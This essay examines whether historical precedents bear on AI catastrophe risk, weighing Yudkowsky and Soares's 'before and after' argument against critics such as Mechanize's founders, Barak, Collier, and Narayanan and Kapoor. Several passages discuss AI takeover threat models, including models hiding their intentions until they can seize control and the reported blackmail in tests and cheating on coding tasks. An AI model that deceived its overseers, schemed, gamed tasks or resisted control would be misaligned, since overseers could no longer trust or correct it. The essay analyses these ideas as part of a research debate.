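# The objection that advanced AI is too new for any historical precedent to apply

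## How people argue from precedent, and what it means to say AI has none

The novelty objection is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence is so new that no past case is evidence about how it will turn out. People raise it in a larger dispute over whether AI systems much more capable than people will prove manageable, as most technologies have, or will end in disaster. Both sides of that dispute cite precedents, or past cases offered as evidence about the new one, such as the spread of electricity or the rise of human beings among the other apes, and the objection applies to all of them.

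Two opposing groups object that advanced AI is too new for historical precedent to apply. Risk pessimists, who think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control, use the objection against people who find the history of technology comforting. Sceptics, who think claims of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to act on, use it against the pessimists. Knowing how an argument from precedent works when nobody disputes it helps in judging both uses.

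### The shape of the argument

An argument from precedent is a kind of argument from analogy. In the standard form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), one case (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In an argument from precedent, the source is a past case and the further feature is how it turned out.

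The discovery that meperidine kills pain is a good example. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds to see whether they relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had seen only with morphine. Because morphine also kills pain, Schaumann guessed that meperidine would too, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did.

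Morphine comes from poppies and meperidine from a laboratory, but this difference didn't weaken Schaumann's guess, because a molecule's origin has no bearing on what it does in the body. So nobody can judge an analogy just by counting similarities and differences. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for such inferences. The strength of an analogy depends on whether the shared features are relevant to the outcome, and finding that out takes knowledge of the particular subject.

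Whether an analogy is close enough also depends on how much one wants to conclude from it. An analogy too loose to support a probability may still be a reason to look further. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the other properties that might be relevant. Susan Stebbing, a later logician, found it "not unplausible" because Reid had claimed so little.

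People usually attack an argument from precedent by pointing to a disanalogy, a difference between the two cases that may weaken the inference from one to the other. English judges do this routinely. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker owed her reasonable care, partly because she had no chance to inspect the contents. Another court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he'd had the opportunity to examine the crane and knew about the defects. His chance to inspect the crane blocked the inference that its supplier owed him the same duty, but the ginger beer case remained a good precedent for lifts.

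### Reference classes and the outside view

Schaumann had a single precedent. Where there are many, a forecaster can do something more ambitious and read off how often each outcome occurred.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned the value of checking how similar projects turned out. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox thought about 40 percent had never finished, and he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book. Minutes before recalling the other teams, Fox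 had made the same guess as everyone else, without connecting it to what he knew about them.

The set of past cases that Fox consulted is a reference class. Taking the outside view means predicting from how such cases turned out, without reasoning about the details of the new one. The team first took the inside view, predicting from the causes at work in their own project, such as the number of chapters left and the pace so far. Kahneman treats the record of the reference class as a baseline, which a forecaster then adjusts. For example, if all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women there. If you learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you guess higher. Kahneman also calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke, and he is right that one anecdote proves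 little.

The experiments are better evidence. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7 percent finished by the date they had predicted. The researchers also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

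In another of the studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 74 percent of their thoughts were about the future, nearly all of them plans, and 7 percent were about their own past experience. Remembering the past was apparently not enough, since students who finished on time had not mentioned it significantly more often than those who finished late. But when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences to their predictions, the optimism disappeared.

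Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), recounts a similar experiment in which planning Christmas shopping in detail made people's forecasts less accurate and did not help them finish sooner. One group described exactly where, when and how they would shop, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. The experimenters asked a second group only when they expected to finish, and the average answer was four days before. Both groups finished an average of three days before Christmas.

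The inside view is still useful. The thesis students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so their plans contained information about who would be slow. But the students were generally too optimistic, and a reference class is good at correcting that kind of error.

Yudkowsky, himself a risk pessimist, thinks the lesson doesn't extend nearly as far as AI. A student's many past assignments resemble one another about as closely as they resemble the next one, and much the same forces are at work each time. Experiments on homework and shopping show that the outside view works in cases like these, but they don't show that it works for a handful of very different events spread over the history of life.

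People who use the method professionally accept a version of this limit. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo recommend the outside view for projects such as bridges and railways, and think it much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate. They add that in very few instances it may miss extreme outcomes, such as those "that lie outside all historical precedents". This exception matters little to someone planning a railway, but it is central to whether AI could cause human extinction, because extinction is an extreme outcome.

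### The precedents in dispute

Some of the past cases that people bring to the argument about AI are reassuring precedents, cited to show that it will turn out manageable:

- **Electricity:** factory owners took decades to reorganise their plants around the electric motor, so society had time to adjust.
- **Aviation:** early flight was deadly, and engineers and regulators made it very safe by learning from crashes.
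- **Failed prophecies:** believers have announced the coming of a new world many times, and the world has carried on.

Others are alarming precedents, cited to show that it may end badly:

- **Human intelligence:** one species of ape became cleverer than the rest, and the fate of the others now depends largely on what it decides.
- **Conquest:** small Spanish forces, with local allies and the help of epidemics, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires.
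- **The origin of life:** a new kind of process began on a dead planet and transformed it, and nothing in the planet's earlier history would have suggested how.

Farming and industry can go on either list, because each made the human economy grow far faster than before, and people disagree about whether another such jump would be welcome. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued at length over whether these are the right precedents.

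Which precedents seem relevant depends largely on what one takes AI to be. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo gives an example of honest reasoning by analogy in which the speaker is torn between seeing AI as a technology and seeing it as a new intelligent species. The first view suggests comparisons with electricity and aviation, and the second with the displacement of the other apes. Kokotajlo also describes an analogy as like a reference class "but with lower standards", because the sample can be small and the similarities weak. By that measure nearly everything on these lists is an analogy; nobody has a large sample of cases showing, for example, what happens to existing inhabitants when a new intelligent species arrives.

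### Four things the objection can mean

Someone who says that AI has no precedent is making a much broader claim than the workman's opponents did. They relied on one difference between a crane and a bottle of ginger beer, and used it against one inference. In its strongest form, the novelty objection applies to every inference from every past case, and the person making it need not name a specific difference. People who say "AI is unprecedented" might mean at least four different things, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

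The most sweeping version of the objection is that nothing resembles AI at all, which would rule out every precedent. It is also the easiest version to refute, since a single relevant resemblance is enough. Companies build AI systems and sell them under competitive pressure, governments try to regulate them, and criminals misuse them, and all of that has happened with other products. A defender could answer that these resemblances are superficial, but that gives up the original claim for a narrower one about which resemblances matter. It is also unclear whether "unprecedented" can mean "resembling nothing", since a thing that is new under one description is usually familiar under another.

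**Nothing resembles AI closely enough to yield a number.** This claim is far more modest and much harder to dismiss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, require credible data on enough past projects to support statistically meaningful conclusions. A few episodes from history and evolution don't meet that standard. Kokotajlo writes that a careful forecaster might reasonably say there are no good reference classes for human-level AI, and that one should therefore use other methods. So a person who holds this view can reject a forecast of the "40 percent fail" kind and still reason from one precedent without statistics, as Schaumann did. Answering the claim requires a good number of cases with known outcomes that are about as similar to AI as they are to one another.

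**Nothing resembles AI in the respect that matters.** The speaker grants that AI may resemble earlier cases in many ways but says those similarities are irrelevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse made this idea precise by requiring that, in any acceptable scientific analogy, the target not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causal relations. Yudkowsky argues in roughly this way. He thinks the AI he has in mind is special because it would improve its own design, so he doesn't treat it as another case of farming, or even of the origin of life.

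Anyone who claims that AI differs from every precedent in some respect has to say what that respect is and show that the outcome of the earlier case depended on it. If the respect is self-improvement, it is a problem for someone who infers from electricity that AI will also change the world slowly, because no electric motor ever designed a better electric motor. It is much less clear that self-improvement affects an inference from aviation that firms in a hurry cut corners on safety. This version of the objection is an ordinary disanalogy applied to many precedents at once, so one has to check whether it holds for each inference.

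**AI differs from past cases only in degree.** It may spread faster than electricity did, or affect more kinds of work. David Hume wrote that as the similarity between two cases falls, "you diminish proportionably the evidence". Some evidence is still left, so the sensible response is to adjust the baseline, as Kahneman does for the basketball player's mother. The disagreement is then about how large the adjustment should be. A difference of degree can grow large enough to change the outcome altogether. A technology that spread in weeks might leave regulators no time to learn from accidents, and the aviation precedent depends on their having that time. But a speaker who thinks AI is like that is claiming it differs in the respect that matters, and has the same two jobs to do.

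## Risk pessimists who say reassuring precedents do not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for about two decades that people will not make AI safe the way they made earlier dangerous technologies safe, by building them, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. That record is the most natural source of reassurance about AI. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Their argument depends on a specific difference between such a system and a car or a plane, and it draws on a more general view, which Yudkowsky reached years earlier, about when the past is a good guide.

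### When to trust past cases

Yudkowsky's condition for using the outside view is that the new case be as similar to the past cases as they are to each other, and homework meets it. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments nine or ten days early but finished only a day or two early, Yudkowsky would bet on about a day early again, even if the student says this time is different. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he compares this forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

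He had once asked for even more. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quotes him wanting data that "verges on i.i.d.", meaning independent draws from one unchanging source.

Yudkowsky uses Robin Hanson's own history of growth as an example of inadequate precedents. By Hanson's count, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy at first doubled every 58 years and now doubles about every 15 years. From these figures, Hanson projected that the next kind of growth would double the economy every week or two. Yudkowsky finds the argument interesting but thinks the cases are too different from one another to support such a figure.

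The condition is loosely worded. Brains and factories differ from each other about as much as either differs from AI, so Hanson's list arguably meets it. But the list lacks a large number of cases and a common mechanism, and the homework example relies mostly on those two features. Someone could even argue that a pattern is more reliable when it holds across such different mechanisms, though that is hard to tell from four data points.

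Yudkowsky also complains of "reference class tennis", in which people argue over which past cases AI belongs with. Hanson groups AI with farming and industry, and another writer grouped it with failed prophecies of a new world. If he had to choose, Yudkowsky would group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their favourite cases, so he would rather set analogies aside and think about causes.

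### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky recommends a "weak inside view" for problems whose underlying causes have changed. The forecaster thinks through the causes and draws only loose conclusions, and only when the considerations strongly favor one side. This view is weak because it yields no numbers or dates.

His example in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) is Moore's Law, here the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. He accepted extending the curve from 2008 to 2015, since human engineers would still be doing the work, but objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence. Machines that think a million times faster than people would fit ten million years of thought into ten calendar years, yet according to the curve, chips would improve only about a hundredfold in that time. Yudkowsky says only that progress ought to speed up, not by how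 much or whether it would still be exponential.

One commenter pointed out that computers already help design chips, but each generation needs more of that help than the last to keep the pace steady, because engineers make the easy improvements first. The commenter said nobody had thought of this beforehand. That is a problem for the method, because a cause the forecaster missed can cancel the one they noticed.

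Yudkowsky wondered how past clashes between a trend and a causal argument had turned out, and could not think of a case. Muehlhauser (2013) gives one in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. The speed of individual processors had risen for decades, through several changes of hardware, which suggested that it would keep rising. People reasoning from physics expected power use and heat to limit it, and in 2004 the trend broke down for those reasons. A researcher who later reviewed the chip industry's official roadmaps found that they contained warnings of a limit at about the right time. The roadmaps also contained speed targets that turned out far too high.

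So the vague warning was good and the numbers were bad, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But this is a single case picked in hindsight, and the engineers knew far more about transistors than anyone knows about how a superintelligence would think. Hanson draws the opposite lesson from that kind of ignorance. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he says new theories are far too easy to invent, so people dealing with something remote should stick to concepts that have already worked on familiar things.

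### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares's book applies causal reasoning of this sort to safety. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing one version after another and correcting the faults that appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same process will fail for superintelligence, because of what they call the gap between before and after. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

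1. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. After that point it can do both.
2. People can learn from failures only before that point, because a failure afterwards may leave nobody alive to learn from it.
3. An AI that could take over is in a different situation from one that could not, so good behaviour before the point is poor evidence of good behaviour after it.
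4. Methods for giving an AI the right goals must therefore be in place beforehand, and must work afterwards on the first try.
5. Difficult engineering almost never works on the first try, least of all when the engineers understand their own creation as poorly as AI developers do.

To conclude that everyone will die, risk pessimists also need the separate claim that most goals an AI might end up with are dangerous to people.

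The pessimists treat AI as new in their claims about learning from failure and about behaviour before and after the point where failure would leave no survivors. An air crash kills the people on board, but it leaves investigators, other aircraft and a public that wants answers. Yudkowsky described the contrast with AI in a comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. He wrote of a gap where people on one side can observe their failures and learn from them, while on the other "failure kills the observer".

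Max Harms of MIRI argues in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that AI need not be strange for humanity to have only one chance to get it right. He imagines astronomers spotting a killer asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and relevant experience flying them, but they still get only one attempt because a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible.

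The asteroid example also shows that irreversibility alone proves little. A team with plenty of spacecraft experience might well hit an asteroid on the first try. Expecting failure with AI requires a reason to think that earlier experience will mislead, and the pessimists' reason is the AI's incentives. They compare the problem to testing a co-worker, Bob, for the job of national dictator by making him mock dictator of his town. Bob may behave very well while the townspeople can still throw him out, but that is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Ordinary machines do not have this problem, because how far a wing bends in a test depends on the load, not on what will happen to the wing if it fails.

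Harms writes that the first truly dangerous AI may or may not be the first to put serious effort into scheming, and he thinks the argument survives either way. He is right that there would still be only one chance if it were not the first, but it is less clear that there would still be good reason to expect failure.

### Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, ask why there should be a sharp line between before and after. Most technologies improve in increments, and the three founders see a long continuum between an AI that can do nothing and one that can easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch it off but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage,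 when the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can watch for problems and correct them.

Barnett and colleagues also compare AI development with genetically engineering people to be cleverer. After enough generations, the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else. But Barnett and colleagues think humanity would have more than one try at making the programme safe, because it could learn from the many generations in between. They add that this process is already working for AI, and that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

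Barak makes a similar case. He doubts there will be a single moment of transition, because AI systems pass human level at different skills at different times. He adds that as the systems improve, people also get better tools for defence and safety research. He thinks the danger is very unlikely to arrive without warning, because a model would have to want nothing less than to take over the world, hide this completely, and identify with its successors closely enough to wait several generations for one of them to act. If people do lose control, he expects them to have had many shots and "missed them all".

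Yudkowsky argues that even if AI becomes more capable gradually, it can still cross a threshold, and methods developed before that point must work after it. Earlier experience helps only if conditions beyond the threshold are much the same. Barak thinks conditions stay much the same at each step, since each new model is only a little more capable than the last one people studied.

Another participant in the discussion under Barak's post explained how that could go wrong. If AI systems can reliably hide their intentions at a much lower level of capability than they need to take over, researchers could catch and study only the schemers below that lower level. Their methods, however, would have to work all the way up to the level where takeover becomes possible. The schemers they caught would also be a misleading sample, since these would be the ones bad at hiding.

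S.K., who wrote a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay, gives an example from *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form. In it, a company improves its models step by step and still goes wrong. People miss one model's bad goals because they cannot read its reasoning, and they discover the problem only with the more dangerous model that follows. A story can show only that such a failure is possible, but this one does show that gradual progress helps most against faults people can see and much less against deliberate concealment. How much gradual progress would help therefore depends largely on whether a tendency to deceive would first appear in models too clumsy to hide it, as Barak expects.

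Clara Collier raised a different objection to the certainty of the book's conclusion in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She argued that the talk of one shot rests on an unstated assumption that existing AI systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. Harms replied that, as he understands Yudkowsky, present work is relevant but insufficient, because researchers can learn from failures on related and probably easier problems but gain no experience with an AI strong enough to take over.

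Collier's reply in the comments under Harms's essay showed that they disagreed less than it had seemed. She would accept a book arguing that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die, but she rejects the claim that nothing anyone plans to do could possibly work. In her view, an AI could surpass human experts across a wide range and still be unable to take over the world, partly because steps such as making biological weapons may require slow laboratory experiments. What happened while AI was at that stage would depend on how people responded. This is a strong objection to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but pessimists can still argue that the risk is large.

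Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' plans for alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend) might work, according to the summary of his June 2026 interview in Reed (2026). But he still sees no compelling evidence that they will survive the transition from human-level AI to something far beyond it, which he thinks could come within two or three years.

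### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

Barnett and colleagues also object that no observation could count against the pessimists' theory. Without asking to see a murderous superintelligence, they think a theory about how training shapes an AI should predict something about existing systems, and that this one does not. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, yet in November 2025, they wrote, people rarely if ever caught an AI plotting to kill everyone.

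Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots until they act friendly, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that when a co-worker brings homemade cookies to the office, this is also consistent with a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe there is such a plan without specific evidence.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because people trust the cookies after meeting a great many co-workers, very few of them poisoners, and the new one is much like the rest. That experience meets Yudkowsky's condition for trusting the past, but nobody has a similar record for AI systems able to take over the world. Unlike the co-worker, AI systems have also been trained for months to seem nice.

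The complaint about testing goes back to 2008, when a reader of Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* objected that a prediction without a date can never fail. If someone predicts that people will one day upload their minds to computers, and nobody has done it by 2060, they can say that it just hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, but said he could not invent dates, and asked whether he should pretend to know when AI would start improving itself.

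Collier makes the charge more sharply, calling the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky was already predicting alien values in 2006, she writes, when he assumed that people would write an AI's code by hand. The book now supports the same prediction by citing the fact that companies "grow" AI systems through training. Harms disputes her account of the older argument. As he remembers it, the argument was that nobody knows how to write down the right values or a process that would find them. If he is right, the argument never depended on how people build AI, and facts about training cannot have strengthened it as much as the book suggests.

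The pessimists' main answer is that their theory does not predict visible plots yet. S.K. writes that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that attacked humanity would gain nothing. A commenter on a January 2026 repost of the Mechanize essay argued more broadly that some dangerous behaviour should appear only in very capable systems, or be trivial to deal with until then. On this view, asking for evidence of it now is beside the point, and one has to judge the reasoning. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics tend to dismiss the set-up as artificial.

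This fairly explains why quiet behaviour today does not refute the theory. But if good behaviour is no evidence against the theory, bad behaviour can be evidence for it only to the extent that the theory made that behaviour more likely than rival views did. The book's online supplement presents six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as what one would expect of AI systems with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things too.

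Barak asked what evidence from current systems would change the pessimists' expectations. One commenter suggested failure rates near zero on safety tests that are within a model's abilities, or a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny early language model, works, though even these would probably not change the commenter's overall view. Researchers can check for both, and can also check whether safety methods keep working from one generation of models to the next. But nobody can check in advance how an AI will act once it is able to take over. That limits the optimists' case too, since they predict that methods that worked before will keep working.

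### How much novelty the argument needs

The pessimists can reject reassuring precedents without claiming that nothing resembles AI, and that claim would undermine their own arguments, which also rely on past cases. Yudkowsky and Soares use failures in nuclear reactors and spacecraft to show how hard it is to get things right the first time, and biological evolution to show that training can produce goals nobody intended.

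Yudkowsky's similarity condition supports the more modest claim that no set of past cases is similar enough to AI to yield a probability. That is enough to reject the argument that AI is very likely to be safe because most technologies turned out safe. It doesn't rebut the argument from cars and planes, because Barnett and colleagues describe how trial and error makes technology safer and expect it to do so again, rather than counting past cases. They can also grant that AI is more powerful than any earlier technology, since they consider this a difference of degree and expect a long series of intermediate systems to give people time to deal with it.

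To answer people who cite reassuring precedents, the pessimists have to show that AI differs in the respect that matters, and here they do identify a difference. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and the tests resemble the real thing. The first condition clearly fails if an AI kills everyone. Barak, Collier and Harms disagree about whether tests on weaker systems resemble the real thing closely enough, and none of them has evidence that settles it. Even if the pessimists are right on both points, they have only removed a reason to expect success. The claim in the book's title also depends on what goals an AI is likely to have and on how seldom first attempts succeed, and the pessimists argue for the second point largely from precedent.

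## Sceptics who say that without precedent catastrophe claims cannot guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, largely because nothing like it has ever happened. They conclude that such estimates should not guide policy, and that governments should not restrict AI development because of them.

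Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of proof is partly political. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, it owes a reason to the many people who would lose something. A forecaster's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction is a reason only if the forecaster can explain the number. They do not object to academics making such forecasts, or to companies using them for their own decisions.

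### Three ways to defend a number

A forecaster who wants to convince a doubter can appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for forecasts of human extinction from AI.

Insurers use past cases to estimate a driver's risk. Their estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers' records they pick, which is good enough for selling insurance. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. When Greece looked as if it might leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, thinks past cases are useful even for such events. Narayanan and Kapoor think comparable cases are much harder still to find for extinction caused by AI, which they call "an event like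 no other". People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

They add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has one correct reference class. So they hold the modest version of the novelty objection, that nothing resembles AI closely enough to yield a probability. They are slightly inconsistent, writing that we can learn nothing about superintelligence from the proposed reference classes, and soon afterwards that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer "qualitative insights". The second statement is easier to defend, and it allows that a precedent could justify concern even if it can't be used to estimate a probability.

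A good enough theory can substitute for past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers similarly use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. Theories about AI are much less reliable. Some forecasters assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain uses, then make further assumptions about how much that is. Even if these assumptions are right, they give no evidence about whether people would lose control of the system.

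That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think still has to rest on past cases or a theory, even if the forecaster cannot put them into words. Without good cases or a good theory, the forecaster is guessing.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters have tried anyway, and their answers are far apart. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast various catastrophes, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nearly half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts, and 29 AI specialists among them answered the question about AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human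 extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that discussion changed few people's minds, although the Forecasting Research Institute had offered money for persuading others. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

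The wording of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. It then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in a "1-in-X" chance. Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, but admitted that the size of this one surprised the team.

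Some people who estimate the chance of catastrophe agree that their estimates have little basis. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10 to 20 percent and calls any such estimate "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). So Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to call the estimates unreliable. But the spread of estimates shows only that many forecasters must be badly wrong, and the low estimates could be the wrong ones.

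### Why track records do not settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not trust forecasts of catastrophe just because the forecasters have been right before. They say nobody should believe someone with a superb record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. They also argue that a track record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always gives the true probability. So does G, except that G never goes below 1 percent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. But each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and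 about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

The Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, shows why. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. When a one-in-a-million event fails to happen, F scores practically zero and G scores 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. On an even-odds question, both score 0.25 whatever happens. G's 1 percent floor affects only one question in a hundred and adds very little to the score there, so F's average advantage over all questions is about 0.0000003. Luck makes scores vary by about 0.3 from one question to the next, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. After a trillion questions, that effect is about as small as F's advantage. For a floor of ε, the number of questions needed grows as 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴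 for the logarithmic score.

These figures are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Gross exaggeration could be detected much sooner by looking only at forecasts of 1 percent. Suppose G gives 1 percent to 300 unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1 percent were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none did. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable.

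Still, the check requires hundreds of unrelated rare events whose outcomes are known within a few years. A forecaster who passed it on floods and coups might still be bad at forecasting AI, just as skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting anything about aliens. The practical conclusion holds, but more because AI is so different from those events than because of the arithmetic.

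Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute compared forecasters' accuracy on those questions with their views about long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. So far, short-term accuracy has not helped anyone choose between the estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

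### Unreliable numbers and negligible risks

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude from this that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Their argument about forecasting doesn't support that conclusion. If no method can justify an estimate of 10 percent, no method can justify one of 0.01 percent either, or show that a restriction would raise the risk. They promised to defend the claim about restrictions in a later essay.

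Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting under the essay wrote that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low, and asked why the policies should not also have to do good if it is high.

People can reject numerical estimates of AI risk and still be terrified of it. In a thread reposted as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains about people exchanging their p(doom), slang for their estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. He would rather they name the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. He also reasonably wants any probability to depend on what people do. Another reader of the 2024 essay noted that companies make AI controllable partly because customers want it, so it is hard to say what the risk would be if nobody tried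 to reduce it.

The tournament shows that people can disagree about the probability of extinction and still agree about what to do. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction risk differed about eightfold. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification has much more force against a ban than against a research grant, because funding research takes away nobody's freedom.

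Some people think uncertainty is a reason to act. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* calls for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1 percent chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly ask where the 1 percent came from, because ignorance alone can't establish that figure. But anyone who rejects the conclusion for this reason must believe the chance is below 1 percent, and that claim needs support too.

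### Whether the estimates are probably too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the published estimates are inflated. If those reasons were strong enough, they would fill the gap in the argument, because a government would then know that the estimates are too high.

Most of the sceptics' objections concern who makes the forecasts. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with others who believe the same. In AI safety circles, a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

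This is plausible, but selection could also work the other way. Someone convinced that AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it, and someone who builds it for a living has good reason to hope it's safe.

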